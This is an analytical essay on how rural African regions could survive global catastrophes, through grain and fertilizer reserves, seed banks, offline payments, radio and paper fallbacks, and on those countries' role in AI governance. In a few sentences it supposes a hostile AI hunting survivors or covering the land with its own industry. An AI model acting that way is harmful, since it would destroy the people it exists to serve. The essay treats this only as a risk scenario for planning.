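Places that take people in can become targets. After war broke out in Khartoum in April 2023, about half a million people took shelter in Gezira, a farming state to the south. In December the Rapid Support Forces attacked the state capital, Wad Madani, and some 300,000 people fled within days, many for the second time that year.

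### How many people would survive?

Rodriguez considers a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves the climate and buildings intact. She thinks civilization would probably continue in some places. But if electricity, industrial farming and government failed everywhere, she expects several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. Her figures vary, and the most optimistic is a few billion survivors.

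The lower figure depends partly on subsistence farmers. Rodriguez assumes there are one to two billion of them and that at least 10 percent could still get what they need to farm. Halving one billion for the initial disaster and taking a tenth of the remainder gives 50 million survivors.

The first number is closer to the total number of people on small farms than to the number who could live without markets. In sub-Saharan Africa, probably no more than about 140 million people could live without markets. Halving that leaves 70 million, and a 26 percent harvest loss would leave some of them unable to feed themselves. Farmers in Asia and elsewhere would add to the total. Rodriguez's estimate that tens of millions could feed themselves straight away therefore looks about right, although it is based on a poor starting number.

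That figure probably underestimates how many people would survive, because there would be food for far more. The world is harvesting almost 3,000 million tonnes of cereals this year, and a loss of 48 percent would leave about 1,560 million. If seed, pests and rot took a fifth of that, the rest would feed about 5.7 billion people at 0.6 kilograms a day, provided no grain went to animals.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) goes further and concludes that methods that need no industry could feed everyone several times over. This shows what is physically possible but is weak evidence of what would happen. Much of the grain grows far from hungry people, on farms that can't work without machines. Iowa has about nine million hectares of maize and soybeans and 3.2 million inhabitants. At 500 hours per hectare, preparing that land with hoes would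 take about 1,400 hours of work from every inhabitant, including children.

In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) model a world in which smoke darkens the sky and farmers grow wheat with working animals and no fertilizer. In the model, farmers eventually harvest enough to meet 80 percent of the world's calorie needs, but animal feed and the collapse of trade reduce this to only 30 percent.

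The conflict estimate is the weakest part of Rodriguez's work, and it greatly affects the result. She expects fighting to reduce four billion survivors to hundreds of millions or fewer, but says she spent one to two hours on the question. Her reasoning about extinction is stronger. If 800 separate groups of 10,000 people each had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

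She acknowledges that this calculation assumes one group's fate doesn't affect another's. That assumption is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but it would fail if the AI that caused the collapse were still hunting for survivors.

The calorie formula gives a rough estimate of how many people rural Ethiopia could feed. With 43 percent of its usual food, it could give about half its residents a full ration of 2,100 kilocalories. With 64 percent it could feed nearly four in five, and with 74 percent about nine in ten. More might survive if families shared food evenly, because people can live for a long time on less than a full ration. A war or a large influx from the cities could make all three estimates too high.

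## What should resilience planning for these regions include?

After the same poor harvest, a rural Ethiopian family could have 43 percent or 74 percent of its usual food, depending on how much grain still reaches its village. Planners can influence that supply before a disaster, and most of the measures are cheap and fairly old-fashioned.

### Stocks of grain and fertilizer

A grain reserve is a public store that a government fills after good harvests and opens when people run short. IFPRI expects the 2026 shocks to push 4.6 million Malawians into undernourishment. Feeding them for three months would take about 250,000 tonnes of maize, which would cost about $62 million at 25 cents a kilogram. An older IFPRI study found that holding a tonne of food in reserve cost $20 to $46, so storage would add $5 million to $11 million.

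Resilience plans should also include safeguards against selling off grain reserves. In 2001 Malawi's government sold nearly all of its reserve, about 165,000 tonnes, partly because donors thought it was too big and expensive. Floods had already damaged that year's crop, and in early 2002 at least several hundred people starved.

Economists disagree about how much governments should store. The World Bank's *Strengthening Strategic Grain Reserves to Enhance Food Security* (2025), a joint report with FAO and the World Food Programme, recommends that reserves be "small, simple, and smart" and used only in emergencies, according to Miller Magazine's *World Bank, FAO & WFP call for grain reserve overhaul* (2025). It cites Zambia's Food Reserve Agency as a warning because the agency has too many jobs, according to Zambia Monitor's *New report warns Zambia, others against overburdening strategic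 grain reserves*. IATP (2024), an American farm policy institute, says governments dismantled many public stocks after buying more grain than they needed.

*Food Price Stabilization in an Age of Overlapping Emergencies* (Weber, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger program, an African Grain Management Facility that would continuously buy sorghum, millet and cassava at a guaranteed minimum price and sell to countries that run short. A stock that buys low and sells high can in principle cover its running costs. The paper's best evidence is China, which holds the world's largest public stocks. Food prices there fell 1 percent between late 2020 and late 2023, while the median rise across the G20 was 23 percent. Cheaper pork probably explains part of the difference, and few African governments could run a system on China's scale.

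Weber and colleagues concede that a small country can usually steady prices more cheaply by adjusting tariffs than by storing grain, because the world market can supply as much as it needs. They consider this risky for countries that lack foreign currency or could lose their trade routes. Malawi has both problems, so it has a much stronger reason than most countries to store grain, preferably in district stores that people can reach without a lorry.

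ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, set up a shared food reserve in 2013 and has used it more than 27 times, according to allAfrica's *Sécurité alimentaire* (2026). The number of food-insecure West Africans rose from 22.1 million in 2020 to 52.9 million in 2026. Feeding that many people for one month would take about 950,000 tonnes of grain, far more than the reserve holds.

ECOWAS (2026) is writing rules that would release help automatically when agreed measurements cross a threshold, and would let its regional reserve send cash as well as grain. It plans to adopt them in 2027. In October the bloc was still looking for predictable funding to fill and refill the stocks, according to allAfrica's *La CEDEAO veut renforcer l'efficacité et la pérennité de sa réserve régionale* (2026). Cash is quicker than grain in a local drought, when traders can bring food from elsewhere, but it would do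 much less in a worldwide failure. Planners who care about the worst cases should therefore not let cash replace the grain.

**Fertilizer** takes less space to store than the food it helps grow. A tonne of urea contains 460 kilograms of nitrogen, which would add about seven tonnes of maize to African harvests at the middle response rate. But it provides no food until the next harvest, and it does little if the rains fail. Urea also generally lasts only several months, and heat and moisture can damage it, according to IFPRI.

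A practical reserve would therefore buy each season's supply one season early and sell the oldest bags first. Malawi's 400,000 tonnes would cost about $200 million at $500 a tonne. Holding them for an extra six months at 10 percent interest would cost $10 million a year, or $1.25 a bag. Malawi could probably afford the interest, but it has struggled to find $40 million a month for fuel, so an outside lender would have to provide the first $200 million.

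In March 2026, West African agriculture ministers discussed a proposal for emergency fertilizer reserves, joint purchase agreements and swap lines (ECOWAS, 2026). Swap lines let central banks lend each other currency so that importers can pay foreign suppliers, but they work only if one of the banks has dollars to lend.

### What the 2026 fertilizer response showed

The price of a bag of fertilizer in Malawi depends heavily on decisions by the Chinese and Russian governments. Arita and colleagues modelled how governments' policies would change world prices while the Strait of Hormuz stayed largely closed.

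| Policy change | Effect on the world urea price |
|---|---|
| Exporters outside the Gulf relax their limits, returning 6.1 million tonnes to the market | Falls below its pre-war level by early 2027 |
| Exporters tighten a little, removing 1 million tonnes | Up $29 a tonne |
| Exporters tighten a lot, removing 3.5 million tonnes | Up $134 a tonne |
| India caps its fertilizer subsidy at the 2022–23 level | Down 1 to 2 percent |
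| South American and South-East Asian governments add new subsidies | Up as much as 5 percent, about $55 a tonne |

Export limits do more damage than subsidies because they take fertilizer off the market when nobody can replace it. Existing factories already run at 85 to 95 percent of capacity when prices peak, and a new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. Subsidies only stop farmers from cutting back on fertilizer, and in India, the biggest urea importer, they were already doing so. A price increase of $134 a tonne adds about $6.70 to a 50-kilogram bag.

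Fertilizer subsidies still hurt countries that can't afford them. IFDC's *Fertilizer Policies Matter as Much as Fertilizer Supplies* (2026) notes that they protect one country's farmers while helping to keep prices high for everyone else. IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security* reports IFPRI's warning that low-income countries may struggle to pay for their own subsidies because of tight budgets and shrinking aid.

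The model's baseline projected that urea would stay above its pre-war price until the end of 2026, but the World Bank's benchmark fell from $472 a tonne in February to $408 in September, according to IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #36* (2026). China had resumed some exports by then, which fits the model's first scenario, though weak demand also lowered prices. Diammonium phosphate still cost 28 percent more than in February.

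Subsidies and emergency programmes in Africa had mixed results. Kenya's subsidized fertilizer reached only some farmers, and the others planted less land or skipped the first application. In Zambia, deliveries reached Central and Southern provinces late in the season. These accounts come from ETG, a trading company that sells fertilizer, in IFDC's *Why Resilience and Precision Must Replace the Old Commodity Model* (2026), but they match earlier complaints from Malawi.

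Claims about such programmes need checking. The African Development Bank's $1.5 billion facility of 2022 helped nearly 16 million farmers produce 46 million tonnes of food, according to allAfrica's *African Governments Need to Take Urgent Action On Fertiliser Shortages*. That is $94 and 2.9 tonnes per farmer. Many smallholders don't harvest 2.9 tonnes in a year, so the total probably counts whole harvests, perhaps over several seasons, rather than the extra food the programme made possible. The same article cites an FAO estimate that losing a tenth of its fertilizer could cut sub-Saharan Africa's grain harvest by up to 25 percent. At the region's average rates of fertilizer use, the loss would be less than 2 percent.

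The cheapest improvements are administrative. IFDC asks coastal countries to schedule fertilizer shipments around their neighbours' planting dates, speed up customs, time trade credit to match the buying season, and share figures on stocks. Malawi can import fertilizer through Beira and Nacala in Mozambique or Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, but a warning that one port is congested is useful only if it comes before the cargo sails.

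### Producing more nearby

**Regional fertilizer plants.** Nigeria, Mozambique, Tanzania and Senegal have natural gas, and Morocco and Tunisia have phosphate. ISS's *The Hormuz chokepoint is threatening Africa's food supply* argues that a few such countries should supply other African countries, and that self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor necessary". Dangote's urea plant near Lagos cost about $2.5 billion and can make 3 million tonnes a year, more than seven times Malawi's total fertilizer use, but it sells mostly abroad. In a crisis, a plant helps neighbouring countries only if they have signed contracts that give them priority over richer buyers and its government allows exports.

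Much smaller plants are possible. Since 2023, a farm near Naivasha, Kenya, has had a solar-powered unit designed to make a tonne of ammonia a day. In a year, that would provide about 300 tonnes of nitrogen, enough for 5,000 hectares at 60 kilograms per hectare. If shipping stopped, such a unit could keep working until it needed a part that nobody in the region could make.

**Legumes and manure.** In trials across Malawi, the agronomist Sieglinde Snapp and colleagues (2010) found that rotating maize with pigeonpea and other legumes produced about as much grain as maize alone with half the fertilizer, and yields were steadier. Rotation mainly requires seed, labour and some land that would have grown maize. Adoption has been slow, partly because pigeonpea is hard to sell and goats eat it after the maize harvest. A 2026 report by FAO and the research network Agrinatura concludes that soil investments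 have to make farming more profitable (summarized in SLU's *New report highlights pathways to improve soil health and fertilizer use*, 2026).

Most African soil policy combines fertilizer with manure and legumes to get more grain from each bag. IITA's *New partnership to strengthen soil health and secure livelihoods* describes a programme of this kind in the Sahel that aims to restore 2 million hectares and reach 1.5 million farmers. Masozi Takondwa Moyo takes a similar approach on a household scale in northern Malawi, using manure and box ridges.

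**Community seed banks** keep a common store of seed for a village, lend it out at planting and take back a little more after harvest. Charities have helped farmers set them up in countries including Ethiopia, Nepal and Zimbabwe. If 100 families each planted 0.4 hectares of maize and 0.1 hectares of beans, they would need about 1.8 tonnes of seed, worth roughly $1,100 as food. Airtight bags that suffocate weevils would add about $50, bringing the total to under $12 a family and making seed one of the best-value measures here. The maize should be open-pollinated, so that farmers can replant it. Neighbouring districts should also hold some of each other's seed, because one drought can empty every store in a valley.

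**Solar mills and pumps.** A solar mill for 100 families would need about 4.5 kilowatts of panels and might cost $8,000. It would replace 2,600 litres of diesel a year, worth $3,800 at Tanzania's April 2026 price, so it would pay for itself in a little over two years if it ran reliably, which is far from certain. In the mid-2010s Zambia ordered about 2,000 solar mills with a Chinese loan of some $200 million, and Zambian newspapers later reported that many stood idle.

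India has subsidized several hundred thousand solar pumps. In Africa, solar pumps should go first to herders' deep boreholes, which depend on diesel. Solar equipment would work poorly under heavy smoke, which is a reason to keep hand pumps and pestles too.

### Keeping money and messages moving

The trading centre in the earlier example would need about $14,000 in extra banknotes, or $28 a household, to get through four weeks without phone payments. The Dutch central bank told people in 2025 to keep 70 euros per adult at home, but a family that buys maize by the bowl can't do that.

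A central bank could hold a cash reserve for households. Until it issues the notes, it pays only to print and guard them. Printing $28 million for a million households, in notes worth about $3 each, would cost roughly $1 million. In an outage, banks could pay each mobile money customer a small fixed sum and charge it to the deposits that operators keep with them. The banks would need a recent copy of customers' balances, which operators could file with the regulator every night.

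**Offline payments** store the balance on a secure chip in a card or phone. Two devices settle a payment by touching, then report it when they next have a signal. Ghana's central bank tested such a card in 2022 in Sefwi Asafo, a rural town with poor connections. Someone who hacks the chip could spend the same money many times before anyone noticed, so issuers cap the amounts. AI-assisted hacking makes those caps more important. Cards cost a dollar or two each, but shops also need readers, and people are unlikely to trust a card they first see during a crisis.

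Resilience plans should include backups for payment records, communications links and tower power. A phone company can keep a second copy of its payment ledger in another city and rehearse switching to it, which could have shortened Sudani's two-week outage in 2024. Governments can pay to keep an old satellite link running, as Niger did. A phone tower that burns 40 litres of diesel a day costs about $21,000 a year to fuel at Tanzania's price, so solar panels and batteries could pay for themselves within a few years.

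**Radio** is better than phones for warnings because one station can reach everyone who has a cheap receiver, without relying on the phone network. Two-way sets, like the radiophones in some Peruvian river communities, let a village reply. A long-range set with a solar panel might cost $3,000, so equipping 1,000 villages might cost $3 million. Villagers should agree beforehand on how to respond to a warning and on a password to verify it, because AI can now imitate a minister's voice.

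**Manual fallbacks.** Ports, customs offices and subsidy programmes need paper forms and staff who have practised using them and are authorized to do so. Costa Rica was unprepared in 2022, when ransomware hit more than 20 government agencies, including the finance ministry, which runs customs. Containers piled up while importers filled in forms by hand. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost of the attack at about 2.4 percent of a year's GDP. A printed list of a million households entitled to subsidized fertilizer would take about 20,000 pages and cost perhaps $2,000.

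### Which measures pay off in ordinary years?

Most of them do, so governments don't have to believe in an AI catastrophe to buy them. The costs in the table are rough.

| Measure | Cost or scale | Catastrophe in which it helps most | Use in ordinary bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain reserve | $62 million for 4.6 million people for three months | Grid attack, pandemic isolation, first months of nuclear winter | Drought, price spikes |
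| Fertilizer bought a season early | $10 million a year in interest for Malawi | Collapse of trade, for one season | Price spikes, late ships |
| Regional fertilizer plant | $2.5 billion; three to five years | Closed sea routes | Some, with supply contracts |
| Legumes and manure | Seed, labour and some land | Long loss of industry | Price spikes, poor soils |
| Community seed bank | Under $12 a family | Loss of industry, war | Drought |
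| Solar mill | About $80 a family | Loss of fuel | Fuel shortages |
| Spare banknotes | About $1 a household to print | Cyberattack on payments | Outages |
| Offline payment cards | $1 to $2 each, plus readers | Cyberattack on networks | Outages, weak signal |
| Spare routes and solar towers | A few years' diesel per tower | Cable cuts, cyberattack | Outages, fuel shortages |
| Two-way radio | $3,000 a village | Pandemic | Floods, disease outbreaks |
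| Paper fallbacks | Thousands of dollars per list | Cyberattack on the state | Software failures |

A three-month food reserve would give farmers time to try hardier crops, but it would not feed a district through several years of reduced sunlight. None of these measures would stop soldiers or hungry townspeople from taking what a village had stored. They would also do nothing against deliberate heating of the whole planet or a hostile AI that had won and was covering the land with its own industry.

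### Cut the dependence, or add a fallback?

Some campaigners want farmers to avoid relying on outside supplies. Tups (2022), in *Golden Bullet or Bad Bet?*, a report for the German charity INKOTA, argues that synthetic fertilizer ties African farming to a crisis-prone system built on fossil fuels. The fall in African fertilizer use after the 2022 price spike supports this view. So does Uganda, where few farmers use fertilizer and so few would be affected by losing it.

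The opposing view is that connection raises incomes, which protect people better than isolation does. In a 2009 study of 15 Ethiopian villages, the economist Stefan Dercon and colleagues found that an all-weather road cut poverty by about 7 percentage points. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that in colonial India, failed rains led to much less severe famines once the railway had arrived. The M-Pesa studies also support this view.

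All of that evidence comes from local disasters, and a worldwide failure would also hit the regions that send supplies by rail. But that doesn't make isolation the better policy. In the earlier example, fertilizer was worth 1.9 tonnes of maize a year to a family with two hectares. If the family gives up fertilizer now to avoid the shock of losing it later, it loses that maize every year instead of once.

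The campaigners have a better point about skills and institutions, which decay when nobody uses them. People can keep them in use without giving up the new system. A farmer who buys hybrid maize, for example, can still keep a plot of millet. Adding a fallback costs a little each year, while cutting dependence can greatly reduce income. A few measures, such as solar pumps and legume rotations, add a fallback and also cut dependence, so they should come first. I would cut a dependence outright only where the replacement works about as well, or where losing the supply would kill people before any fallback could start, as with diesel at a herders' borehole.

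### Societal adaptation to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Governments and companies can limit which systems anyone builds or releases, or society can adapt so that a given system does less damage. The researchers expect limits to weaken as training becomes cheaper and more people can do it, and they note that users can remove or bypass many safeguards.

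They trace harm through a chain in which someone develops a system, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can act at three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or costlier, for example through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them.
- **Defence** stops the use from succeeding, as when a power company finds and fixes its software flaws first.
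- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, with backup power or a rehearsed plan to restart the grid.

Nearly everything in the table limits the harm a catastrophe does. Grain stores and radios, for example, reduce the number of people who go hungry because of an attack on a refinery, but they don't make the attack less likely.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results. Their examples are illustrations, and they don't claim that each would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that coping with a shock means preserving a system, while adapting may mean changing it. A village that wants both phone payments and its old credit habits faces a small version of that choice.

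A common objection is that resilience built in rich countries will not protect poor ones. Rich countries' defences depend on engineers who can restart a grid, hospitals with spare beds, officials who can call an AI company, and institutions that people trust. Money can't create these quickly. So a company shouldn't treat strong defences in America or Europe as permission to release a dangerous model, because the model will also be available where those defences are missing.

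Remedies have to exist where the harm occurs, and so do most defences. Some defences, such as vaccines and free security updates, can come from elsewhere, but somebody still has to deliver or install them. Avoiding a catastrophe depends less on local action. If companies everywhere screened orders for synthetic DNA, people in Miller Hill would be safer without doing anything. Poor regions therefore depend on foreign governments for avoidance and on their own governments for remedies.

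### A say in how others govern AI

The strongest reason for weakly digitized countries to take part in AI governance is that local stockpiles can't protect a village from a runaway AI, and the decisions that might prevent one are made elsewhere. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* explains why rich countries have often preferred to meet alone. Small groups agree faster, only a few countries build leading systems, and others may copy the rules later, as many did with Europe's data-protection law.

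Adan argues that because AI spreads, agreements will eventually need countries that had no part in writing them. If one country fails to stop the publication of a tool for designing biological weapons, everyone is exposed. Excluded countries also tend to distrust the agreements. Adan cites two economic agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeiting, that seem to have failed partly for this reason. There is also a moral argument for including poor countries, since their people will live with the consequences.

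Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, claim that some of these countries have leverage because they can host data centres, supply the workers who rate AI answers during training, and regulate local companies that modify openly released models. Countries in the Global South have also shaped global rules, for example by arguing that public health should come before drug patents. But India, Singapore and Brazil have most of the technical leverage. Malawi and Liberia have little, and would have to act through the African Union or a similar bloc.

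Such a bloc could seek a promise from fertilizer exporters to keep shipping in an emergency, or early warning when an AI company finds that its model can attack the software used in African ports. Either would matter more to farmers than a seat at a summit. IICA's *The Hidden Cost of Fertilizer Export Restrictions in Times of Crisis* describes a "race to close" in which each exporter's limits prompt others to impose their own. A promise made in advance might slow that race, though governments facing angry farmers at home often break promises to other countries.

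### What national plans cover now

AI planning and food planning are mostly separate. None of the national AI strategies that NTI reviewed covered biosecurity. Wiaterek and colleagues report that the Africa Declaration on AI, adopted in Kigali in 2025, focused more on development than on systemic risk. They argue that safety makes adoption easier, citing M-Pesa, which spread partly because people trusted it.

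Food plans take the loss of imports more seriously, but they mostly assume a disruption elsewhere while the rest of the world keeps working. The Nairobi Declaration of 2024 commits African governments to more regional fertilizer production and healthier soils. ECOWAS has launched a $500 million project to make West Africa self-sufficient in rice by 2035. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, reports that experts want special economic zones for fertilizer factories in Central Africa. All of this would help in a repeat of 2026, but a factory that needs foreign parts and engineers would help much less if industry failed everywhere.

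Some of the plans also create weak points. IFDC's *African Union Insights on Fertilizer Market Developments in Africa* (2026) praises electronic vouchers and mobile payments for getting fertilizer to farmers more efficiently and making public spending easier to check. Those benefits are real, but a programme that runs on electronic vouchers also needs the printed list.

A government could find many of these gaps with a drill in which officials in one district spend a week handing out subsidized fertilizer with no phone network, no national database and a fixed ration of diesel. A drill just before the rains would be the most realistic, but it would also do the most damage if it went wrong, so the first one should probably involve only a few villages and take place well before planting.
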